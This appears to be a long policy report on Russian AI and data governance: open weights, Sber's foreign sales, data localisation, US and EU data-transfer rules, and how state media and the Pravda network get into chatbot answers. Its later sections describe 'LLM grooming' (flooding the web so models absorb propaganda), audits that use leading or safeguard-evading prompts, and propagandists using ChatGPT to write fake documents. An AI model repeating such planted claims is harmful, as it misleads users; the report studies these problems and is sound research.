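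Part of the Russia Program's argument is inconsistent. Its example of American leverage is the ability to cut off software in 2022, yet it recommends open weights because nobody can switch them off. American open models might spread technical habits, but they would not let Washington make a similar threat. The value of those habits is also uncertain, since two decades of using Microsoft and Oracle did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

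The case for isolation rests mainly on military use. A model that summarises contracts can also summarise intercepted messages, and the United States has no way to check who runs it in Russia. T-invariant describes AI research at Moscow State University and its joint university in Shenzhen that could serve both civilian and military purposes, including drones and software that judges people's mental state from how they walk. It says the FSB, Russia's main security service, controls the vetting of civilian research. A promise to use a model only for civilian work would be worth little in such a system.

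Withholding the weights of American open models would deny Russia very little while Chinese weights of similar quality are free. Blocking chips has a much larger effect, because chips are scarce and nobody can copy them like a file. Withholding weights would matter more if American open models moved far ahead of Chinese ones, because Russian companies and the army would then have more reason to use them.

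A special offer to Russia seems unnecessary for now. Yandex's customers got GPT-OSS without one, and they would probably get better open models the same way.

### Sber's offer to foreign governments

Sber is looking for customers among countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that lack the money to develop their own AI, according to the Atlantic Council. Russia's 2026 AI law makes promoting Russian models abroad an official aim. In an interview before the St Petersburg economic forum in June, Vedyakhin said that "friendly" states want models that are trained on local material and reflect their own traditions.

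Kohanets quotes Vedyakhin as saying that such a model would at first be slower and "in some areas not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek". Foreign partners can already download GigaChat for free, but he said they lack specialists who can adapt it and keep it from producing content their governments don't want. Sber would mainly be selling that work.

The AI Alliance Network could help Sber find buyers. Putin launched it in December 2024, and it has 28 members, according to *The Kremlin*, an article from the Indian think tank Gateway House. The article calls the members countries, but its notes explain that the network unites national AI associations from the BRICS group of emerging economies and other partners. Membership therefore does not commit a government to buying anything.

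There is little evidence of sales. Vedyakhin said that foreign partners had asked Sber to install its models and offered to pay, but he named none of them. Gateway House cites an announcement that India plans to use GigaChat in several sectors, but the announcement came from Sber's own Indian branch. The article also says that participants at the June forum signed more than 1,000 agreements, several of them on AI. Its examples are a deal between Sber and Russia's finance ministry, one between the companies ITMO Highpark and VSP Global, and one between a Russian university and a Chinese media group. The article doesn't describe any of these as a foreign government's purchase of a Russian model.

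Downloads are another rough sign of demand. Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models, recorded 1,308 downloads of the main version of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in a month. Few organisations can run such a large model, and the count excludes copies obtained elsewhere, but it doesn't suggest wide use abroad. Kiselev, the economist who blames Russia's institutions for its technological lag, calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector.

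### What would a buyer control?

The Atlantic Council points out that the law does not specify whether a foreign government would get a copy to run and change as it liked, or only access to a service in Russia. The contract would also have to specify who manages updates and content filters, and who can suspend the service.

Suppose an African health ministry wants an AI assistant for its clinics. It could download GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, whose weights take up about 432 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and fit on one server with eight H200s. The ministry could then inspect the model, retrain it and keep using it after a dispute with Moscow. But it would need engineers to do this, and with them it could equally start from Qwen or DeepSeek.

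If Sber installs and maintains the model on the ministry's server, the ministry keeps a working copy but may depend on Sber for new versions and repairs. It would have more control if the contract gave it the adapted weights, the training data and the right to hire another company. The ministry would have the least control if the model ran in Moscow, because Sber could cut off access, as the host of any model can.

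The law may push Sber to serve foreign customers from data centres in Russia. A model with sovereign or national status must process requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and it is unclear whether a copy on a server in another country could keep that status. American sanctions on Sberbank are another risk for buyers, since they could make banks and chip suppliers wary of the project.

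## Where must data be kept, and who can reach it?

Russia requires companies to collect its citizens' personal data in databases inside the country. The United States and the EU mostly let companies choose where to store data, but American rules restrict who may obtain large sets of sensitive data, and EU rules restrict transfers to countries that protect personal data poorly. Outsiders may still be able to read data stored at home if a foreign supplier runs the server. Local storage makes the data easier for the home government to obtain.

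### From the blocking of LinkedIn to the 2025 rule

Putin signed Law No. 242-FZ in July 2014, four months after Russia annexed Crimea. Officials presented it as a way to give citizens more control over their data and as a security measure during the Ukrainian crisis, according to the law firm Cooley's *New Russian Law Will Require Personal Data of Russian Citizens to be Processed*. From September 2015, a company that collected Russians' personal data, whether Russian or foreign, had to record and store it in a database in Russia, but could still send a copy abroad.

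LinkedIn, the American professional network, did not comply. A Moscow court ruled against it in August 2016, and Roskomnadzor, the state internet regulator, had the site blocked that November. Google's penalty has been lighter and gives it little reason to comply. In August 2026 a Moscow court fined it 3.8 million roubles (about €41,000) for refusing to store Russians' data in Russia, according to RIA Novosti's *Суд оштрафовал Google за отказ локализовать данные россиян* (2026).

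Russia's data localization rule became stricter on 1 July 2025. Companies collecting Russians' personal data previously had to use Russian databases, and now they are also forbidden to use foreign ones, according to *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025) by the consultancy B1. There are exceptions for journalism, court proceedings, international agreements and some work of state bodies.

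The change targets a common workaround. Suppose an airline's booking form saves each passenger's details in Moscow and instantly copies them to the airline's main system in Frankfurt. Denuo warns that such arrangements, which use the Russian database only to pass data on, may now be illegal. The new wording probably also directly binds contractors such as cloud providers.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company may still keep a copy abroad. B1 thinks the new text may signal a stricter approach, while the law firm Lidings believes companies may still transfer data abroad after first collecting it in Russia. The statute seems to support Lidings, because the ban applies when a company collects data, and a separate article still sets out how to send personal data abroad, according to the copy published by the legal database ConsultantPlus.

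Under that article, the company must first notify Roskomnadzor. If the destination country is party to the Council of Europe's data protection convention or is on Roskomnadzor's list, the transfer can begin at once. Otherwise the company normally has to wait up to ten working days. The FSB and the defence ministry can ask Roskomnadzor to forbid a transfer. If it does, the company must make sure the foreign recipient destroys any data it has received.

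### A state pool of anonymised data

Localisation leaves Russians' data spread across many companies. An August 2024 law lets the Ministry of Digital Development gather some of it, in anonymised form, in a state system called the "State Lake". The mechanism took effect on 1 September 2025, and its aims include training AI, according to Denuo's *Russia introduces law on anonymised datasets* (2024).

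The ministry sends a company a list of the data it wants. The company removes any information that identifies people, using methods the government has agreed with the FSB, and uploads the result. Denuo reports that the company has five working days to do this through the online portal. The ministry then groups the records into datasets, on condition that nobody can identify the people they describe.

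A draft decree would let the ministry demand data to deal with emergencies, terrorism and infectious disease, and for economic and social research, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian state to gain greater access to personal data stored by businesses* (2024). The research purpose is broad enough to justify requests for almost any data.

Government bodies can use the datasets immediately. Businesses have to wait a year for recent data that came from other companies. Businesses must also be under Russian control, judged by the same voting test that the 2026 AI law applies to developers of sovereign and national models.

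Nobody may copy a dataset out of the system, so a developer has to train its model there. That would suit a small model, such as one that predicts hospital admissions, better than it would suit a language model, which needs a large cluster of GPUs. The law also forbids giving foreigners the results of the processing unless a treaty, a federal law or the president allows it. If a model's weights count as a result, Sber could not train GigaChat on these datasets and then publish the weights for anyone to download.

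The datasets can include health records. Denuo's summary lists health among the excluded categories, but the law itself makes an exception for anonymised health data used to improve public administration. Removing names does not always hide people's identities. A record that combines a small town, a date of birth and a rare illness may fit only one person, and a government body has other registers to compare it with.

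A business association of more than 30 large organisations asked the government to keep foreigners' data collected outside Russia out of the system, according to www1.ru's *Rules for transferring personal data of foreigners to "State Lake"* (2025). Without such an exemption, a Russian company with customers in Finland might have to choose whether to obey a demand from Moscow or European privacy law.

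Training data could also come from sources other than the State Lake. Under the 2026 AI law, developers of sovereign and national models are to receive access to government datasets. The central bank also planned to consider wider access to data for AI in finance, according to Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia to assess possibility of implementing measures* (2025).

### What the security services can reach

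The FSB can look up a particular person without anonymised datasets. Under the Yarovaya laws of 2016, registered internet services must give the security services certain information on request, along with the keys to decrypt messages. They must also install SORM, the equipment the security services use to request data, and are forbidden to reveal how it works, according to *Yango's EUR100M GDPR fine*, from the marketing news site PPC Land.

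In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's system for intercepting mobile phone calls violated the right to privacy. One reason was that officers did not have to show the phone company a court order, so the company had no chance to object.

A law in force since September 2023 goes further for taxi companies. They must keep the addresses, times and customer's phone number for every ride for at least six months, and open their information systems to the security services on request. *User X with driver Y traveled from point A to point B* (Konttinen, Reiter and Dmitriev, 2023) reported that the FSB would get round-the-clock access to data from Yandex's taxi service, including data on rides abroad.

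AI could make such records easier to search. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports on leaked documents about PAUK, an assistant that a contractor in Kazan was building for the FSB. It was meant to combine media reports with material from closed sources. An officer could have asked its chatbot about a person and received a date of birth, phone number and number plate. The contractor planned to use Meta's open-weight Llama 2 but stopped work in autumn 2025 without delivering a working system. The documents are therefore evidence that the FSB wanted such a tool, but not that it has one.

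### The American Data Security Program

Since 8 April 2025, the US Data Security Program has restricted who can get American hospitals' records, though US law does not generally require hospitals to keep them in the country. The US Department of Justice's *Data Security* page calls the program "effectively export controls" and lists AI development among the ways hostile governments could use Americans' data. The department began enforcing the rules in July 2025, according to Health Law Advisor's *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers*.

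The program covers six "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. It also applies to "covered persons", which include companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least 50% owned by such companies or by those countries' governments, and foreigners who live in those countries or work for a covered company.

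The final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), prohibits certain business deals, including selling or licensing bulk sensitive data to a covered person, which the rule calls data brokerage, and most deals that give a covered person access to bulk human genetic data. An American company that sells data to any other foreign buyer must forbid the buyer from reselling it to a covered person.

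Restricted transactions are contracts with suppliers, employees and investors. They are legal if the American company follows federal security requirements and has annual audits, according to PolicyRisk, a compliance website.

Most of the rules apply only to "bulk" data, and the count runs over 12 months. The law firm Wiley's *DOJ and CISA Issue New National Security Program to Regulate Foreign Access* and Healthcare Law Insights (2026) give these thresholds:

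| Type of data | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other biological data of this kind, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Certain identifiers, such as names linked to social security numbers | 100,000 people |

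If a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest threshold among them applies. Certain government-related data has no threshold. According to Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, the rules still apply to data that has been anonymised or encrypted.

### A request for 12,000 health records

Suppose a cloud company registered in Serbia asks an American hospital group for the health records of 12,000 patients to train a diagnostic model. A firm in Moscow owns 60% of the company. The Russian stake makes the company a covered person, even though Serbia is not a country of concern.

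The threshold for health data is 10,000 people, so 12,000 records count as bulk. The rule would still apply if the hospital group deleted the patients' names. It would also apply to two deliveries of 6,000 within a year, because the rule adds them together.

If the hospital group sells the records or licenses their use, the deal is data brokerage and the rule prohibits it. Some medical research and drug approvals are exempt, but an ordinary commercial training project is not. The company would need a special licence from the Justice Department and would be unlikely to get one.

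The two sides might instead sign a supplier contract under which the company stores the hospital group's records. That would be a restricted transaction and could be legal, but the security requirements are meant to keep covered persons from seeing the data in usable form. The company could store encrypted files but could not train an ordinary model on them.

With 9,000 records, the deal would fall below the threshold, and only other laws, such as those on medical privacy, would restrict it. If those records contained face scans used for identification, the threshold would drop to 1,000 and the deal would again be illegal.

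The hospital group could still deal with an American subsidiary of the Serbian company, because the rule treats a company organised in the United States as American unless the Justice Department names it as a covered person. The subsidiary would then be forbidden to pass the records to its owners.

The program blocks one of the simplest ways for a foreign government to get Americans' data, which is to buy it. It does not address hacking, and it cannot retrieve data that brokers sold before 2025.

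### European privacy law and Yandex's taxis

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets conditions for sending personal data outside the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, but it does not require companies to store data in Europe. Transfers are simplest to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate, and Russia is not one of them.

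For data transfers to other countries, companies usually sign standard contracts that bind the recipient to European standards. A contract cannot bind the FSB, so the sender also has to check whether local law would let the authorities override the contract.

Yandex's taxi app, Yango, became a test case for these rules in Finland and Norway. In August 2023 the Finnish regulator temporarily banned the app from transferring data to Russia because of a new Russian taxi law, according to Reuters' *Finland and Norway ban Yandex from transferring data to Russia* (2023). The regulator suspended the ban within two months, after its review indicated that the law did not apply as it had feared, according to IAPP's *Finland's DPA lifts Russian data transfer ban* (2023).

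The Dutch regulator led the later investigation because the app's operator was registered in Amsterdam, and it took a harsher view. On 1 April 2026, it fined the operator's parent company, MLU, €100 million and banned further transfers. The Finnish and Norwegian authorities took part in the decision, according to Meduza's *Yandex subsidiary fined for transferring Yango taxi users’ personal data to Russia* (2026). The fine was about 0.8% of Yandex's 2024 revenue, against a legal maximum of 4%.

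The company kept data including passengers' locations and drivers' social security numbers on Russian servers until 27 November 2023, according to PPC Land. It had encrypted the data but stored the keys on the same servers, so the encryption gave little protection. It then moved the data and the keys to Amazon's cloud in Frankfurt, but kept sending encrypted copies to Russia.

The regulator decided that this was still not enough. One person had been a director of both MLU and the Russian company that received the copies, so the Russian side could foreseeably have obtained the means to identify users. The regulator also found that the operator had used the wrong type of contract, and that Roskomnadzor is not an independent regulator. MLU plans to challenge the fine. It says it stored the data only in the EU and that outsiders could not read it.

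The case against MLU is strongest for the period when the keys were in Russia. The argument about the shared director is easier to challenge, because it relies on a job title as evidence of access, and the overlap ended in May 2024. But the regulator only had to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, not that the FSB had read anyone's data.

The EU's rules on sending personal data abroad apply to transfers to other countries too, and are not a sanction on Russia. In 2024 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States, according to DW's *Dutch watchdog fines Uber over driver data protection* (2024). Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China.

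### Why the server's location does not settle access

In 2013 American investigators demanded emails from Microsoft, which refused because they were stored on a server in Dublin, Ireland. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires an American provider that receives a valid order to hand over data it controls, wherever the server is. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) points out that this requirement conflicts directly with the GDPR.

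A German clinic that rents a server in Frankfurt from an American company keeps its data in Germany, but an American court can still order the company to hand it over. The United Kingdom has agreed with the United States to let investigators in each country send orders directly to companies in the other. A CLOUD Act order is narrower than SORM because the provider sees it and can contest it in court.

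Remote access also weakens the protection that local storage provides. An engineer in Bangalore or Seattle with an administrator's password can read a database in Moscow or Paris, and a government can pressure the engineer or the employer.

If only the customer holds the encryption key, the provider can hand over only unreadable files. This works well for storage but not for most hosted AI, because the model normally has to process readable text. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, but the customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is usually American.

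| Arrangement | Location of the data | Who could obtain readable data |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow clinic, Russian cloud provider with the keys | Russia | The provider and the Russian authorities |
| German clinic, American cloud provider with the keys | Germany | The provider, the German authorities and, with an order, the American authorities |
| German clinic that holds the only keys, American cloud provider | Germany | The German authorities, with an order to the clinic |
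| Russian official using ChatGPT through a reseller | Usually abroad | The reseller, OpenAI and, with an order, the American authorities |

### Russian officials and Western chatbots

Igor Ashmanov, a Russian IT entrepreneur who campaigns for digital sovereignty, warned at a December 2025 meeting of Putin's human rights council that officials who use Western language models for everyday work will inevitably leak state secrets. Putin acknowledged the risk but replied that AI adoption was irreversible and needed strict human control, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

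Government data can be exposed without a hack. An official who pastes a draft decree into ChatGPT to shorten it sends the text to an American company. One such message may reveal little, but hundreds from the same ministry could show what it is planning. If the official accesses ChatGPT through a reseller, the reseller may see the draft too.

No public count shows how many officials do this, and "inevitably" is Ashmanov's prediction. Localisation law is a poor remedy because it covers personal data, and a draft decree may contain none. Giving officials a good model on the government's own servers would probably work better, and for this purpose it would matter little whether the weights came from Sber or Alibaba.

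### What localisation achieves and what it costs

Localisation protects Russians' privacy mainly from foreign companies and governments, and offers little protection from the Russian state. Roskomnadzor answers to the digital ministry, and in practice it fines companies and individuals but not government bodies, according to the analysis the Dutch regulator relied on.

On paper, Russia's personal data law forbids fully automated decisions with legal consequences unless the person agrees in writing or a federal law allows them. People can object to such a decision, and the organisation must consider the objection within 30 days. Kasperskaya's complaint that the AI law lacks safeguards against automated decisions is therefore only partly right, though parliament can create exceptions whenever it wants.

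Localisation benefits the Russian security services less than it might seem, because Russian companies would have to cooperate with them anyway. It adds the records of foreign companies that comply, but the data of those that refuse, such as Google, stays abroad.

The best argument for localisation comes from 2022, when SAP announced that it would close its Russian cloud. A company with its customer records in a Russian database did not have to ask a foreign supplier to return them. But the localisation law covers only personal data, so it did not protect a factory's designs or accounts. A local database may also run on foreign software that no longer gets updates.

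Localisation helps less with AI training. It keeps records within the Russian government's reach, but it doesn't give developers permission to use them. Language models also learn mostly from text, much of which is already on the internet. The State Lake could be more useful for specialised models in medicine, transport or finance, if the anonymised records keep enough detail.

Under localisation rules, foreign companies either pay to run separate databases in Russia or leave, and their users lose the service. Russian companies have to compete for the country's scarce server space. A global business may face the same expense in many countries. According to Malikussaid and Sutiyo, about 40 countries had nearly 100 localisation measures between them by early 2023.

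Keeping all data within a country's borders can also be dangerous. After Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government changed its rules so it could move state databases to clouds abroad, where Russian missiles could not reach the servers.

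## Can a model carry its maker's politics across borders?

A model can carry its maker's politics abroad, mostly in its weights. It can also pick up the politics of a government that had no part in making it, because developers train models on text from the open internet and many chatbots search the web. Researchers have measured bias of both kinds, but they know much less about whether it changes people's political views.

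Moscow and Western governments have similar fears. Putin argues that foreign models quietly instil foreign values, and Russia's 2026 law requires sovereign and national models to pass a values check. Western officials worry more about Russian text getting into Western models. EUvsDisinfo, a project of the EU's diplomatic service, calls Russia's efforts to get its text into these models "a major global security threat".

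### Four ways politics gets into an answer

The first influence is the training text. A model learns which words usually follow others, so if a president controls most of the newspapers in a language, a model trained on them will tend to describe the president as they do.

Developers then have human raters compare pairs of answers, and tune the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. If a company told its raters to mark down any answer that called the war in Ukraine an invasion, the model would learn to avoid the word even though nobody had banned it.

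Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check users' questions and the model's answers. They can block a question or replace an answer with a stock refusal. A chatbot with live web search summarises pages it has just found, so it can repeat a false claim that was never in its training text.

Only some of these influences stay with a model when somebody downloads it:

| Influence | Does it come with the weights? | What the new owner can do |
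|---|---|---|
| Training text | Yes | Train the model further on other text |
| Tuning by raters | Yes | Tune it again with different raters |
| Filters | Usually not | Add its own, or none |
| Live search | No | Choose the search engine and exclude sites |

A Russian bank that downloads Qwen therefore gets the results of Alibaba's training and tuning but doesn't have to use Alibaba's filters. Further training may not remove all of the original slant. T-Bank's training could even reinforce it, because the bank tuned its Qwen-based model largely on answers from other Chinese models.

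### Refusals and omissions in Russian, Chinese and Western models

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison that includes Russian models. The researchers, from Ghent University, analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about", followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. They asked each model in whichever of Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish it supported. Seven of the models were American (counting Google's Gemini twice, with different filter settings), three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli.

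The study separates two kinds of censorship. "Hard" censorship is a refusal to answer, whether through an error message, a stock reply or the model's own words. "Soft" censorship is the omission of something that at least 80% of the models mention, such as an accusation of war crimes against a general. The researchers use "censorship" loosely, because they usually cannot tell whether a developer intended the refusal or omission.

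Refusals made up 3.3% of all answers, or about 5,200, but they were far from evenly spread:

| Model | Refusals | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat (Russia) | Very high in Russian, and highest about people born in Russia | Not among the highest |
| YandexGPT (Russia) | Very high in Russian and high in Spanish, and highest about people born in Russia | Among the highest |
| DeepSeek and Qwen (China) | Highest in Arabic, and higher about Chinese figures than others | Not among the highest |
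| Wenxiaoyan, from Baidu (China) | Low about Chinese figures | Among the highest |
| Gemini with its default filters (United States) | Highest of the Western models, especially about people from rich countries | Not among the highest |
| Claude (United States) | Higher in Chinese than in other languages | Among the highest |

GigaChat and YandexGPT often gave stock replies, which suggests that they used filters. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former US president, YandexGPT returned a message that many websites had information on the topic and a link to Yandex's search page. DeepSeek refused to discuss Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

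The findings on refusals are stronger than those on omissions. YandexGPT, Wenxiaoyan and Claude also wrote shorter answers than most, and a short answer leaves more out whatever its maker's politics. The 80% rule also relies on a mostly Western group of models to decide what belongs in an answer, so Noels and colleagues warn that it may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models. Some refusals are not political either, because a model may not recognise a name.

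Both Russian models in the study are now several versions old. A later but much smaller test covers Alice, Yandex's assistant. Ihor Samokhodskyi, who founded the research group Policy Genome, asked six AI models seven questions about the war, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. *I tested Russia's AI* reports that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86%) and refused to answer six of the seven English questions.

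This is almost the reverse of the Ghent result, in which YandexGPT refused most often in Russian. The studies used different Yandex products and different kinds of questions, so Yandex may have changed its approach, or it may treat claims about the war differently from requests for biographies.

Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice correctly answering that Russian forces were responsible for the massacre in Bucha, then replacing the answer with a refusal seconds later. This looks like a filter overriding the model, which means the model can be less censored than the product. Samokhodskyi interprets it as proof that Russia has turned AI into a weapon. But the recording does not show who ordered the filter, and a company that could be prosecuted for what its chatbot says about the war has its own reasons to install one.

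The four Western models in the same test endorsed no propaganda and were 86–95% accurate, though Samokhodskyi criticises them for treating who provoked the war as a matter of perspective. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but used Kremlin terms such as "special military operation" in two of its seven Russian answers. A Chinese company has no obvious reason to add Russian propaganda for Russian speakers only, so the Russian text the model trained on or retrieved is a more likely cause.

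*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek returned an error or an empty reply for only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics. But the model's final answers often left out points that had appeared in its written reasoning, especially about the Chinese government or calls for collective action. A Russian ministry that checked DeepSeek only for refusals would find very few and miss these omissions.

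### How state media gets into foreign models

The best evidence that a government can influence models it does not control concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached nearly 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have missed most of them.

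The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted Chinese news. After just 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and human judges who did not know which language had been used for each question picked the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance.

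The study also covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less media freedom, prompts in the country's language tended to produce answers more favourable to its government. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.5, across 38 countries.

Russia is not one of the 37 countries, and the effect may be weaker there because many Russian speakers live abroad and the exile press is large. The Russian government's control of domestic media could still affect a model's answers in Russian without anyone in Moscow planning it. Waight and colleagues believe the influence they measured was mostly unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to seek it.

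### The Pravda network

Many Western researchers believe Russia is already trying to influence models. They point to the Pravda network, a group of websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts the network's output at about 3.6 million articles on 150 domains.

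Few people appear to read the sites, which led some analysts to conclude that they are meant for machines to read. This tactic, called "LLM grooming", involves flooding the internet with text so that large language models (LLMs) absorb it in training or find it in a search. The network can also reach chatbots through Wikipedia, which most developers use to train their models. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors regularly used the network's articles as sources.

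Some developers have responded by filtering their training data. *TildeOpen LLM (2026)* describes how the makers of a European model excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions, then filtered the remaining Russian text by topic. Filtering can miss claims that other websites have copied from the excluded sites, and it doesn't affect what a model finds through live search.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

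In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about 33% of their answers. This figure made the network famous. According to The Decoder, the chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of cases, and the other 18.2% were inconclusive.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and found that only 5% of answers supported disinformation. About 8% linked to the Pravda network, but only 1% used those links to back up a false claim. The researchers submitted 13 questions in Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city:

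13 questions × 4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 sessions = 416 answers

They argue that NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, did not publish all of its questions, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as false. The last criticism can explain only part of the gap, since NewsGuard put debunked claims in a separate category.

The wording of the questions matters more. In an earlier audit, NewsGuard prompted chatbots about each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from a "malign actor" who wanted disinformation, according to a summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A chatbot that writes a fake article on request has failed a safety test, but that failure is weak evidence of what it tells someone who wants the facts.

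A 2025 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, shows the effect in numbers. The Insider reports that chatbots cited Russian state or Kremlin-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased questions and 24% for manipulative ones. The overall rate depends on the mixture:

overall rate = (share neutral × 11%) + (share biased × 18%) + (share manipulative × 24%)

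With equal numbers of each type of question, the result is about 18%, as ISD reported. If eight in ten questions were neutral and the rest were split evenly, the result would be 13% for the same chatbots.

The number of questions matters too. The usual margin of error for a rate p is roughly:

margin = 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of independent observations. For a rate of 5% and 416 answers, the margin is about 2 percentage points. But the 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and a chatbot often gives much the same answer to a repeated question. If all the answers to each question had been identical, n would be 13 and the margin would be about 12 points. The true uncertainty is between the two. Gemini alone produced 14 of the 21 bad answers, so the choice of chatbots also affected the result.

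Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary. Their most useful finding may be that all 34 answers citing the network came in response to narrow questions about claims that reputable media had barely covered, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. No answers to questions about well-known false claims cited it. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages.

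This is good evidence that the network has not broadly corrupted the models. It is weaker evidence that Russian efforts don't matter, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids whether or not it targets them.

### What the 2026 audits add

The largest audit so far is *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026). Its system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. Fewer than 10% of the answers to propaganda-based questions matched Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

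Greene and Shapiro's preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs (2026)*, criticises earlier audits for using few questions, not disclosing how the questions were written and ignoring random variation between answers. Greene and Shapiro want more funding for tools like theirs, but their result is probably not alarming enough to help them get it.

Other 2026 audits report much higher figures, mostly because they ask about something else:

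| Audit | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| FDD, March | Questions about international conflicts | Most answers cited propaganda that served US adversaries |
| Demos, July | 3,000 answers about claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet | About 17% supported the claims and 52% rebutted them |
| GDI, October | Claims on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a caveat |
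| Greene and Shapiro, December | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, counts citations and covers several adversaries. A chatbot can cite a state newspaper to dispute it, so the report's citation count cannot be compared with the share of answers that endorse a false claim. The British think tank Demos also found that 31% of answers used the outlet's claims without naming the source, as reported in InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

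GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately looked for the worst case. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and other media ignore, and got 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, but many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all answers, that is:

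Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%
Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact, so an auditor who asked only once could have reported either result.

GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Sites on the list had appeared in 30 of 34 answers before the exclusion and appeared in one after it. But Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before, possibly because other pages contained them too.

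These results fit with Greene and Shapiro's. A person who asks a leading chatbot who started the war is unlikely to get Kremlin propaganda, but one who asks about an obscure village might. This is a weakness during a war, because a new claim often has only one source for the first few hours.

### Writing propaganda with ChatGPT

Russian propagandists also use Western models as writing tools, which requires no change to the models. In October 2026, OpenAI said in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind a campaign in Latin America that it calls "Dark Clark". The operators set up a fake Social Research Center, supposedly devoted to the Indian diaspora in the region, and hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

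Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of it seemed to target politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that they also used it to write updates for their bosses. Much of the centre's published research was the employees' own work. OpenAI concluded that the operation closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

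An earlier campaign promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts whose sovereignty index made Western countries look worse than Russia. The operators told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were writing in Russian, but the website still called Germany's "traffic light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", from the Russian for "traffic light". OpenAI judged the campaign's impact fairly limited, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*.

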